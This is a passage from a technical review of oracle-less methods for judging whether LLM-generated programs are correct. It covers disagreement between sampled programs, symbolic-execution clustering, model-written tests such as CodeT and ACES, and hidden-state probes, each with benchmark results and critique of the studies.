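Generating 50 programs instead of 10 detects another 9% of the faulty tasks on MBPP and 11% on HumanEval. Raising the temperature, which makes the samples more varied, can improve detection without generating more programs. Ten GPT-4o programs detected 54% of the faulty MBPP tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and 81% at 1.0, as many as 50 programs did at the default of 0.6. Adding inputs helps much less. Going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raised detection on MBPP only from 68% to 74%.

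Detection rates varied widely between models. On HumanEval, incoherence detected 92% of the faulty tasks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two Claude models made far fewer errors, but their errors were usually the same in all ten programs. This fits the earlier evidence that a larger share of stronger models' errors are self-consistent, and it suggests that detection rates measured on older or smaller models will overestimate the rates for current ones.

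Valentin and colleagues also propose using incoherence to compare models without an answer key. They ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any incoherence, and again by the share of tasks on which a single sampled program was wrong. The rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Such close agreement depends on the models being about equally varied in their output. A model that wrote the same wrong program every time would have zero incoherence and rank first. The method is therefore risky for comparing models with very different sampling behaviour, and a developer could improve a model's rank just by lowering its temperature.

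### Tasks with more than one right output

Valentin and colleagues' proof that detection by incoherence never produces false positives assumes that every input has exactly one right output. The conference version of the work, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026), makes this assumption explicit by requiring a correct and deterministic reference program for each task.

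Many ordinary tasks have more than one correct output. If a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10, then for the list 1, 9, 4, 6 one correct program may return 1 and 9 and another 4 and 6. The same happens when a task asks for a random shuffle, or for a list of names in no particular order. A more careful comparison can solve some of these cases, for example by sorting both lists first, but someone has to know that order doesn't matter.

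Vague descriptions cause the same problem. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, discuss an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and strings. The description does not specify how to compare a number with a string, or whether decimals count. To pass the benchmark's tests, a program must return the largest whole number. A program that returns the largest number, whole or decimal, fails them, although it follows the description just as well. Randomly changing the inputs can add to the problem, because the new inputs keep the same data type but may fall outside what the task covers. For example, if a task takes the side length of a square, adding −10 to an input of 3 gives −7, for which there is no right answer.

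The experiments could not have revealed false positives of this kind, because any difference from the benchmark's reference program counted as an error. When two programs give different outputs, at least one must differ from the reference, so it counts as wrong even if its output is acceptable. The MBPP results suggest that this matters. Claude 4 Opus is a far stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its mean error on HumanEval was much lower (0.06 versus 0.16), but on MBPP their errors were similar (0.27 and 0.30). Many of the MBPP errors probably come from differences between the description and the reference program, which better programming would not remove.

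Like semantic entropy, incoherence gives all the samples for a task a single score. If one of ten programs is wrong, the task counts as correctly detected, but a developer who received one of the nine correct programs would still get a warning. So "no false positives" applies to the set of samples, not to each program in it.

Disagreement can still be useful when the description is faulty, because it shows that the developer should clarify the task. Richter and Papadakis tested versions of the benchmarks with deliberately vague, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, incoherence was on average 2.79 times as high on these as on the originals. They then simulated a system that runs the sampled programs and asks the user a question whenever the outputs differ. A second model, which knew the intended program, played the user. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised GPT-4.1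 mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, all the sampled programs were wrong in the same way, so the system returned a wrong program without asking a question.

Such failures also occur with the original descriptions. Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B. All ten were wrong in the same way on about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. With the vague, incomplete or contradictory versions of MBPP, the rate was 23% to 55%. These results used the benchmarks' own test inputs, which a developer would not have. When a model generated the inputs instead, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose slightly on most of the altered benchmarks but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

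### Comparing programs on symbolic inputs

Random inputs can miss a difference that appears only in rare cases. If two programs differ only when a number equals 48,611, a thousand random numbers will probably not include it. Symbolic execution looks for such cases by running a program on unknowns such as $a$ instead of actual values. It records the conditions for taking each branch and the result the program then computes.

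The faulty program for task 121 is a simple example. When the input is a list with one unknown element, $a$, the correct program returns $a$ if $a$ is odd and 0 if it is even. The faulty program starts at position 1, finds nothing there and returns 0 in both cases. The results differ when $a$ is odd, so the list $[1]$ is a counterexample to the programs' equivalence.

Sharma and David used this method to form the clusters for semantic entropy. For each problem they sampled five programs and compared every pair with CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python. If CrossHair found no counterexample within ten seconds, the two programs went into the same cluster. If A matched B and B matched C, then A and C also shared a cluster. Each invalid program went into its own cluster.

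The time limit biases the result towards confidence. If the tool cannot analyse a pair of long programs in ten seconds, the pair counts as equivalent, just like a pair it has checked thoroughly without finding a difference. Because equivalence is transitive, one such pair can also merge two clusters that behave differently. Sharma and David's entropy formula biases the result towards uncertainty. As printed, it sums $-\log P(C)$ over the clusters without weighting each term by $P(C)$, so a rare cluster contributes more than a common one. For five equally weighted programs that split 4–1, the standard formula gives 0.50 nats and theirs gives 1.83.

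For GPT-3.5 on easy LiveCodeBench problems, replacing symbolic clusters with clusters based on natural-language inference weakened the correlation with the share of tests passed from −0.56 to −0.04. With symbolic clusters, the correlation was almost as strong on medium problems (−0.52) and hard ones (−0.49) as on easy ones. For CodeGen-6B, a much weaker open model, symbolic clusters gave a correlation of −0.24 on easy problems. Both models are now several generations old.

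Sharma and David also tried a measure based on mutual information. They add the model's first answer to the prompt, sample again, and measure how much the new answers depend on the first. A strong dependence suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. This measure needs more sampling and did worse. Its correlations were between −0.17 and −0.24 in the three settings where they report a significant result, which were easy problems for both models and medium problems for GPT-3.5.

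A developer could use the entropy score to withhold unreliable programs. Sharma and David chose the threshold on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, after removing some of the incorrect answers to balance the data. Decisions based on symbolic clusters were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% for decisions based on the probability of the answer. They also report that the method wrongly accepted an incorrect program in 0.01% of cases. That figure can't be right as printed, because the benchmark has 831 problems and a single mistake would already be 0.12%. The reported rates of 81.2% correct decisions and 17.5% wrong rejections are consistent with a rate of about 1%.

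### Tests written by a model

Comparing programs' outputs with each other uses no information about what the right output is. A test provides that information by pairing an input with an expected output, so a program either passes or fails. A model can write tests from the task description, but it may get the expected output wrong. Identifying the correct tests would require a correct program, which could itself only be identified with correct tests.

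In CodeT (2022), a model writes many programs and many tests, and the software runs every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. A group's score rises with the number of programs in it and the number of tests they pass, and CodeT picks a program from the highest-scoring group. The reasoning is that correct programs and correct tests all agree with one another, while mistakes tend to differ.

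CodeT counts every test equally. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights each test by how well it agrees with the others. It leaves out one test at a time, ranks the programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass, and calculates the AUROC of this ranking with the omitted test's results in place of the correctness labels. The AUROC is high if the programs that pass the omitted test also tend to pass more of the others.

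Take four programs for task 121. A and B are correct, while C and D start the loop at position 1. A model has written five tests, and the last one has the wrong expected output:

| Input | Expected output | A and B | C and D | AUROC against the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 7, 1 | 12 | pass | fail | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | pass | fail | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | pass | fail | 1 |
| 2, 4 | 0 | pass | pass | none, since all pass |
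| 5, 8, 7, 1 | 1 | fail | pass | 0 |

The last test favours programs that fail the others, so it gets no weight. The fourth test is correct but does not help to choose between the programs. In the simpler of the two versions of ACES, the weight of test $j$ is

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ \text{AUROC}_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \cdot p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of programs that pass the test. Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected value of this quantity before negative values become zero is nearly proportional to the test's true usefulness, which is the pass rate of correct programs minus the pass rate of incorrect ones. The second version, ACES-O, adjusts the weights repeatedly, so that better weights give a better ranking and a better ranking gives better weights.

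Sun and colleagues compared the methods on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each method chose one program per problem, so this is a within-question test. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct program.

| Method of choosing | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
| Outputs most like those of the other programs | 73.0 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
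| CodeT | 78.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Most tests passed | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| ACES-O | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

On HumanEval, adding expected outputs written by a fairly weak model gave considerably better results than comparing the programs' outputs alone could. On MBPP, adding them helped little, and counting the tests passed did worse than comparing outputs. Among the tests that favoured either correct or incorrect programs, about 26% favoured incorrect ones on MBPP, compared with 19% on HumanEval.

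ACES works only if the tests favour correct programs on average. If, in the example, the model had written three tests that count positions from 1 and only one that correctly counts from 0, ACES would have given the correct test no weight and chosen a faulty program. This happens in practice. On the 14 MBPP problems with the worst tests, no method chose a correct program more than once.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined why 100 tests were invalid. The most common problem, found in 28% of them, was that the test required something the task description did not. Another 15% were based on a misreading of the description's logic, and 12% handled an edge case incorrectly.

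### Mistakes that the tests share with the code

Agreement between programs and tests is good evidence only if their mistakes are independent. When one model writes both, it can misread the task in the same way twice. Sun and colleagues' proof assumes that, given whether a program is correct, its results on different tests are independent. A shared misreading breaks this assumption, because faulty programs then pass all the tests that contain the same mistake.

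The risk is greater if the model sees the code before it writes the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, among them GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. From the programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs, they chose the one for each task that failed the fewest reference tests. Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected 25% of these faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

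Both percentages are low partly because the experiment selected faults that are hard to find, but the difference between them shows that the faulty code itself makes the tests worse. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests for buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. Many instead passed on the buggy version and failed on the repaired one, which would make a correct program look worse than the faulty one. Reasoning models wrote more of these misleading tests than other models.

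A developer can avoid part of the problem by generating tests in a separate conversation that contains only the task description. The tests can still repeat a misreading that comes from the description or from the model's training. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests are much better at catching errors typical of models than errors typical of human programmers, such as numbers that grow too large for their data type. Tests from a different model, or a few expected outputs from the user, provide more independent evidence.

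Self-written tests can still be useful when the model is good at the task. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) reports accuracies of 79.1% and 71.4% in identifying the best of several solutions with ten tests per problem. Models that were better at solving the original benchmark problems generally wrote better tests, so the tests are least reliable for the models whose programs most need checking.

### Costs and the need for a sandbox

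Generating the programs usually costs much more than running them. According to Richter and Papadakis, generating one Claude Sonnet 4.5 program for each of 378 MBPP tasks costs about $1.30 in total, ten per task cost $13.04, and 25 per task cost $32.60. Being 95% confident that a further sample has less than a 1% chance of behaving differently requires about $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 300$ programs per task that all behave alike, which would cost over $391 for the benchmark. By the same formula, ten matching programs only limit that chance to about 26%. Running the same ten programs on more inputs does not lower this limit, because it doesn't show what an eleventh program would do.

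The number of runs can also be large. Valentin and colleagues make 1,000 comparisons per task, which takes 2,000 runs, mostly of very short programs. Sun and colleagues run 200 programs on 500 tests, for a total of 100,000 runs per problem. Comparing five programs symbolically takes up to 100 seconds, at ten seconds for each of the ten pairs.

All of these methods need a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program cannot damage files, reach private data or use the network without permission. Nobody has checked the programs at this stage, and a wrong one may delete a folder or never stop running. Time and memory limits stop endless loops, but they also affect the scores, because a correct but slow program may time out and appear to disagree with the others.

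Small functions such as those in HumanEval and MBPP are easy to run in a sandbox, and each returns a single value. Larger software may need a database, particular library versions or a network service, and it may change files as well as return values. The environment then has to start in the same state for every run, or two identical programs may give different outputs.

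## Reading correctness from the hidden states of finished code

A probe on a language model's hidden states can predict whether a finished program is correct without running it. Once trained on programs labeled as correct or incorrect, the probe needs only one pass of the model over the task description and the program.

### From a program to a score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Put the task description and the program into one prompt and feed it to the model. The model writes nothing. It only computes hidden states for the text it receives, so the program can come from a person, from another model or from the same one.
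2. Take the hidden state at the last token, or the average over the program's tokens, at every layer.
3. Repeat this for programs with known labels, and find a direction at each layer that separates the correct ones from the incorrect ones.
4. Choose the layer whose direction works best on a separate set of labelled programs.
5. Score a new program by how far its hidden state extends in that direction.

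Some researchers save the hidden states while the model writes the program, which avoids an extra pass through the model. Klassert stores the text and later runs it through the model using different software. He found small differences in token probabilities between the two software packages, so the replayed hidden states closely approximate the originals.

There are two common ways to find the direction. The mean difference subtracts the average hidden state of the incorrect programs, $\bar{a}_-$, from that of the correct ones, $\bar{a}_+$, at layer $l$:

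$$v^{(l)} = \bar{a}_+^{(l)} - \bar{a}_-^{(l)}$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. It takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair, subtracts the average difference, and finds the direction along which the results vary most. Either end of this direction could stand for correctness, so the researcher uses labelled examples to decide which one does.

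Either way, the score of a program $x$ with hidden state $h$ is its projection onto the direction:

$$s^{(l)}(x) = \sigma^{(l)}\,\frac{\langle h^{(l)}(x),\, v^{(l)}\rangle}{\lVert v^{(l)}\rVert}$$

The numerator is a weighted sum, as in the linear probes described earlier. The sign $\sigma$ is always $+1$ for the mean difference, but for PCA it is chosen from the examples and can be $+1$ or $-1$.

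The mean difference and PCA fail in different ways, as Ribeiro and colleagues explain. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one that tracks correctness and one that tracks length. For three pairs of programs, subtracting the incorrect program's hidden state from the correct one's gives (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0). The mean difference is (1, 0), which is the correctness direction. PCA gives the length direction instead, because the differences vary only in the second number. PCA can therefore miss the correctness direction whenever something else varies more across the pairs.

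Now suppose that correct programs also tend to be shorter, with differences of (1, −1), (1, −2) and (1, −3). The mean difference becomes (1, −2), so length counts twice as much as correctness. A short incorrect program at (0, 0) scores 0, while a long correct one at (1, 3) scores (1 − 6)/√5, or about −2.2. This happens because the mean difference includes every property that differs systematically between the correct and incorrect programs.

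In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built an early probe of this kind for ordinary language. They trained a small neural network on hidden states from true and false statements and tested it on topics left out of its training data. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues found that probes predicted correctness best from the hidden states at the tokens containing the exact answer, and that probes often failed on datasets they had not been trained on.

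### Probes that pool programs from many tasks

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested a probe called OPENIA on five open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The probe is a small neural network that predicts whether a program is correct from the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Each model wrote ten programs per task for HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval. DevEval has 1,825 tasks, each of which is to write a function inside an existing software project. The reported scores pool programs from different tasks, so this is an across-question test.

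When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, OPENIA's accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.79. When Bui and colleagues trained it on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, accuracy fell to between 0.56 and 0.69. Part of this drop probably comes from the wording of the prompts, which differs between the benchmarks and affects the hidden states. In a preliminary experiment, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72.

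The best layer also varied. On standalone tasks, it was layer 16 for Code Llama 7B, layer 20 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and layer 28 for Magicoder. All three models have 32 layers.

The last token can be a poor choice too, because models often add an explanation after the code. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three models had to write a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. All three wrote almost the same faulty program, which checks for a sum of two squares instead. One answer ended with "correctly" and the other two with "False". OPENIA classified the first answer as incorrect but the other two as correct.

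Their alternative, AutoProbe, learns which hidden states to use. It takes four tokens (the first and last of the whole answer, and the first and last of the code) at regularly spaced layers. Each of these hidden states $h_i$ gets a weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{w^\top h_i + b}}{\sum_j e^{w^\top h_j + b}}$$

AutoProbe multiplies each hidden state by its weight, combines the results into one vector and passes it to a neural network classifier. It learns $w$ and $b$ together with the classifier. In a test with CodeGemma 7B on MBPP, accuracy was 0.70 with equal weights and 0.76 with learned ones. Replacing the neural network with logistic regression, a linear classifier, gave 0.77, so the network's extra layers did not help.

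Both studies published how many programs were correct and incorrect, so the probes can be compared with a constant guess. The table shows the probes' accuracy on HumanEval after training on MBPP. The second column shows the accuracy of giving all of a model's programs the same label, whichever is more common.

| Model | Same label for every program | OPENIA | AutoProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
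| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, the models that solved the most HumanEval tasks, both probes were less accurate than calling every program correct. About 64% of these models' MBPP programs were correct, compared with 79% and 73% for HumanEval, so a probe trained on MBPP may rank the HumanEval programs well and still have low accuracy because it rejects too many. AUROC would show whether the ranking is good, but both studies report accuracy and related measures that depend on a threshold.

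The two probes are more accurate on DevEval, at 0.75 to 0.87, but for most of the models, always predicting that a program is wrong would be about as accurate, because 75% to 88% of the DevEval programs were wrong.

Both studies included text baselines: two classifiers trained on embeddings of the code, and OpenAI's o4-mini as a judge. The probes usually beat the classifiers, but o4-mini was far more accurate than the probes on HumanEval.

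Tests on other programming languages gave higher scores, but these are hard to interpret. Vu and colleagues used programs in eight languages, training on seven and testing on the eighth. AutoProbe's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80, and OPENIA's was 0.76. The HumanEval tasks were the same in every language, so the training data contained solutions to the test tasks in other languages. A probe could therefore score well by memorizing which tasks are hard.

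Bui and colleagues also used OPENIA to choose one of several programs for the same task, where the probe can't rely on differences in difficulty between tasks. On new tasks from the same benchmark, this raised the success rate from 63% to 67% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, from 51% to 57% for Code Llama 7B and from 69% to 73% for Magicoder. When the probe was trained on a different benchmark, the gain was one or two percentage points. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether an individual program is correct, but much less than the pooled results suggest.

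### Newer models and the location of the fault

Klassert repeated the across-question test in 2026 with four more recent open models. Each wrote ten programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks and 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, and all programs for a task stayed in the same part of the data. He used hidden states from the last layer only. A classifier made of many small decision trees gave these AUROCs:

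| Model | LiveCodeBench, last code token | LiveCodeBench, first token of answer | BigCodeBench, last code token | BigCodeBench, first token of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

On LiveCodeBench, the hidden state at the first token of the answer already predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86. The model has not yet written any code that could contain faults, so most of the signal there comes from the task and from the model's state before it writes the program. Reading the hidden state after the program is finished raises the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. The benefit of using the finished program is clearest for Olmo on BigCodeBench, where the increase is 0.10.

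More elaborate probes did not help. A recurrent neural network that processed the hidden states of all the code tokens in order did worse on LiveCodeBench than a probe on the best single token for all four models, by 0.01 to 0.11. Klassert reports an F1 score of 0.96 for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench, but calling every program correct would give 0.93. He had removed the half of Nemotron's answers that contained no program, and 87.5% of the remaining programs were correct.

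A developer who learns that a program is probably wrong still has to find the fault. Klassert therefore also trained probes to score individual lines, which requires a label for each line. He obtained these labels by repairing wrong programs:

1. A second model, Nemotron 3 Nano, received the task and a wrong program by Qwen3-Coder or GPT-OSS-20B, with an instruction to change as little as possible.
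2. It had up to four attempts, and Klassert kept the first repair that passed all the tests.
3. Software compared the two versions token by token. A line counted as faulty if the repair changed any of its tokens, apart from spaces and comments. If the repair inserted new code, a neighbouring line counted as faulty.

In a manual check of 100 programs, the labels matched the visible fault in nearly 90%. The most common problem was a repair that inserted code and slightly changed the text around it.

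Locating faults was much harder than judging whole programs when correct and incorrect programs were mixed together. When the probe only had to rank lines within programs known to be wrong, its top three included at least one faulty line in 81% of cases in the best setting. Random picks can also score well if many lines are faulty. In Qwen3-Coder's wrong programs, 42% of lines were labelled faulty, because some repairs rewrote large parts of the code. If every program had that share, three random lines would include a faulty one about 80% of the time. The share varied between programs, which lowers this figure, but chance still accounts for much of any hit rate on such programs. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 17% of lines faulty, the same calculation gives 43%.

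Klassert ran no within-question test on whole programs.

### Picking the reference solution out of four programs

OPENIA, AutoProbe and Klassert's probes mostly had to score programs for tasks of varying difficulty. In the 2025 study that compared the two programs for task 121, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues instead had the probe compare four programs for the same task: the benchmark's reference solution and three attempts that had failed the tests, written by other language models. The probe succeeded if it gave the reference solution the highest score, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

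The test covered 151 HumanEval tasks and 457 BigCodeBench tasks that Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all failed. The hidden states came from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Finding a direction takes very little data, so the test used PCA on only 15 pairs of programs for HumanEval and 46 for BigCodeBench. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest success rate among the four models.

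| Method | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| Confidence rating in words | 25–38% | 7–41% |
| Probability of replying "True" | 24–41% | 7–27% |
| Projection of the hidden state | 50–56% | 41–61% |

The probe did better than the model's outputs in every case, but the correct program was always the reference solution and the incorrect ones were always written by language models. On BigCodeBench (first row), choosing by token probability found the correct program far less often than guessing would, because the models nearly always gave at least one failed attempt a higher probability than the reference solution. The reference solutions must therefore look different from model-written code, and a probe could learn to recognise that difference instead of correctness.

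A second experiment removes this clue by comparing only programs written by the same model, with no reference solutions among them. Each of the four models wrote ten programs per task, and the same kind of probe chose one of the ten. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen program was correct, alongside the percentage for a random choice.

| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, probe | BigCodeBench, random | BigCodeBench, probe |
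|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.0 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.5 | 85.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 35.5 | 35.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 76.9 | 63.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On BigCodeBench, a probe that had found the reference solution in half of the cases now did worse than a random choice for all four models. These tasks were very hard for such small models. The percentages correspond to between 3 and 28 solved tasks out of 367, so each difference on its own could be due to chance. On HumanEval, the probe improved Qwen's results a great deal, made no difference for CodeLlama and made OpenCoder's results worse.

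Directions based on other data sometimes did better. One based on five invented tasks beat the random choice on BigCodeBench for three of the four models. The experiment's text baseline, a separately trained ranking model called RankEF, scored close to the best probes on BigCodeBench. Few of the differences between methods were statistically significant.

### 576 versions of the same probe

All these results depend on one recipe. It used PCA and the last token, a plain prompt to find the direction, and a prompt about the "amount of correctness" to score new programs. In the 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much each of these choices matters. They used the same four models and the same choice among four programs, and varied everything else:

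- the method, PCA or mean difference
- the hidden state, from the last token or averaged over the answer
- the prompt for finding the direction, which was plain, mentioned correctness, or told the model to write a correct or an incorrect program
- the prompt for scoring, which was plain or mentioned correctness
- the data for finding the direction, from the test benchmark, from MBPP+ (a version of MBPP with more tests) or from invented tasks.

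With two benchmarks and four models, this makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations. The instruction to write a correct or an incorrect program appears only in the step that finds the direction, because it reveals the label.

The choices made an enormous difference. On BigCodeBench, the 2025 recipe found the correct program in 40% to 43% of cases in this rerun. The mean difference with averaged hidden states and plain prompts found it in 71% to 77%, the best result for all four models. But the same configuration was not the best on HumanEval, where the last token worked better:

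| Hidden state (mean difference, plain prompts) | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 71–77% | 50–64% |
| Last token | 48–54% | 65–75% |

No configuration was best everywhere, and on HumanEval the best one differed from model to model. Only the choice of method had a consistent winner, with the mean difference generally beating PCA on both benchmarks. The scoring prompt also had to suit the prompts used to find the direction. With a direction from prompts that mention correctness, read at the last token, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 63% to 69% if the scoring prompt also mentioned correctness, and 37% to 55% if it did not.

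Ribeiro and colleagues measured these effects with an analysis of variance, which divides the spread in accuracy among the choices and their combinations. If a choice accounts for 20% of the variance, a fifth of the spread comes from differences between its options, averaged over the other choices. A combination accounts for variance when the best option for one choice depends on the option picked for another.

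Using the last token instead of the average helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. These effects cancel out when the benchmarks are pooled, so the choice alone accounted for less than 1% of the variance, while its interaction with the benchmark accounted for 12%. Together, all terms that involve the benchmark accounted for about 47%.

On BigCodeBench alone, the combination of the two prompts accounted for the largest share (26%), followed by the choice of hidden state (20%), the combination of hidden state and scoring prompt (15%) and the method (14%). On HumanEval, the model accounted for 51% and the scoring prompt for 20%. A researcher who tunes a probe on one benchmark therefore learns little about how to set it up for another.

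### Finding the direction on other data

A probe is most useful on tasks without labelled programs, but accuracy fell when the direction came from a different set of tasks. Averaged over all configurations, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% when the direction came from other BigCodeBench tasks, 35% when it came from MBPP+ and 22% when it came from invented tasks. On HumanEval, the averages were 50%, 43% and 42%, in the same order.

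When the variance analysis included the source of the data, that source accounted for 75% of the variance on BigCodeBench and 18% on HumanEval. These shares depend on which options Ribeiro and colleagues included. For example, leaving out the invented tasks, which did very badly on BigCodeBench, would lower the 75%.

Some individual results are better than the averages. With the mean difference, the last token and plain prompts, Qwen's accuracy at identifying the correct HumanEval program was 74.5% with a direction from HumanEval and 79.1% with one from MBPP+. OpenCoder's accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 71.0%, while Mistral's fell from 64.6% to 55.1%.

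Other results were far below the 25% expected from guessing. One configuration, which averaged the hidden states and used prompts that mention correctness, scored 65% to 67% on BigCodeBench when its direction came from BigCodeBench data. When the direction came from the invented tasks, the score fell to about 13% for three of the four models. A score this far below chance means the direction tends to favour wrong programs, so it probably reflects a property that goes with correctness in the invented tasks and with failure in BigCodeBench.

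### Pairs that differ only in the fault

The direction can also reflect differences between reference solutions and failed attempts that don't affect correctness. For task 121, one program goes through the list with a loop and a running total, while the other uses a single expression. They also use different variable names, check for oddness in different ways and visit different positions in the list. Only the difference in positions affects correctness.

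Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner direction from pairs without these extra differences, so they created pairs by mutation, which means making one small change to a correct program. In the reference solution for task 121, a mutation could replace the condition `idx%2==0` with `idx%2!=0`. The program would then add up the odd numbers at odd positions, the same fault as in the model's attempt, but its code would otherwise match the reference solution.

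The experiment had four steps:

1. Software applied 20 kinds of change to the reference solutions, such as replacing an operator, changing a constant or deleting a statement.
2. It ran the changed programs and kept those that failed the benchmark's tests, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrote faulty programs without changing their behaviour, for instance by renaming variables. The purpose was to keep the probe from relying on surface details.
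4. The software ran the rewritten programs and kept those that failed in the same way as before.

The table shows results for the mean difference when the pairs contained only the reference solutions and their mutants, averaged over the four models and the remaining choices.

| Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs of a reference solution and its mutant | 83.3% | 71.6% | 50% |
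| Four real candidates, direction from mutants | 19.6% | 47.6% | 25% |
| Four real candidates, direction from failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% | 25% |

The probe could distinguish a correct program from a mutant, a copy with one fault, even on new tasks. But on BigCodeBench the same direction was useless for finding the correct program among real candidates, partly because the best layer for mutants was not the best one for real candidates. Choosing the layer on real candidates raised the accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. On HumanEval the direction from mutants did only about five percentage points worse than the usual one. Adding the rewritten programs made little difference, and accuracy was 19.0% on BigCodeBench and 48.5% on HumanEval.

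Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from an altered copy of itself is a different task from judging independent attempts. They also note that the mutations may not resemble the mistakes models make. Klassert had avoided mutations for a similar reason and used only faults from the models' own programs.

Another possible explanation is that the usual direction relies partly on differences between reference solutions and model-written code. The mutants are altered reference solutions, so their direction can't contain those differences, and its accuracy on BigCodeBench is far lower. The probe's failure to choose among a model's own BigCodeBench programs also fits this explanation. Pairing reference solutions with faulty code that a model had rewritten didn't help, so recognising a model's habits in naming and formatting is probably not enough. The explanation could still hold,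 because the rewritten programs keep the overall plan of the reference solution, whereas an independent attempt can use a different algorithm or be much longer.

The direction from mutants may also rely on a shortcut. A small random change usually makes a program less natural, so the direction could partly measure how unexpected the code is to the model. On BigCodeBench, reference solutions were more unexpected to the models than failed attempts. A direction that measured this would favour the failed attempts and score below 25%, as this one did. On HumanEval, the direction from mutants worked best for Qwen (60.7%) and OpenCoder (52.5%), the same two models for which token probabilities worked best in the 2025 study. Four models are too few to establish this explanation, and nobody has tested it directly, for example by comparing the direction's scores with the probability of each program.

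Ribeiro and colleagues ran no text baseline in the 2026 study, so their results don't show how much of the 71% to 77% could be achieved from the programs' text alone. A fairer test of the hidden states compares correct and incorrect programs that the same model wrote for the same task. Campos and colleagues had such programs. When they compared programs for the same problem in new programming languages, their results were much closer to guessing than the best results with reference solutions.

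## Predicting success before the answer is written

Klassert's probes predicted correctness on LiveCodeBench fairly well at the first token of the answer, before there was any code to inspect. A probe used this early could warn a developer before the model writes the code. Other researchers read the hidden state slightly earlier, at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but written nothing. To train the probe, they save this hidden state, let the model answer, and label the state by whether the answer is correct.

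Such a probe could be detecting difficulty, since some tasks are hard for every model. It could also be detecting familiarity, since HumanEval has been public for years and a model may have seen task 121 and its solution in training. The hidden state could also contain something like a plan. For task 121, it might already make a loop that starts at position 1 more likely, and with it the wrong program.

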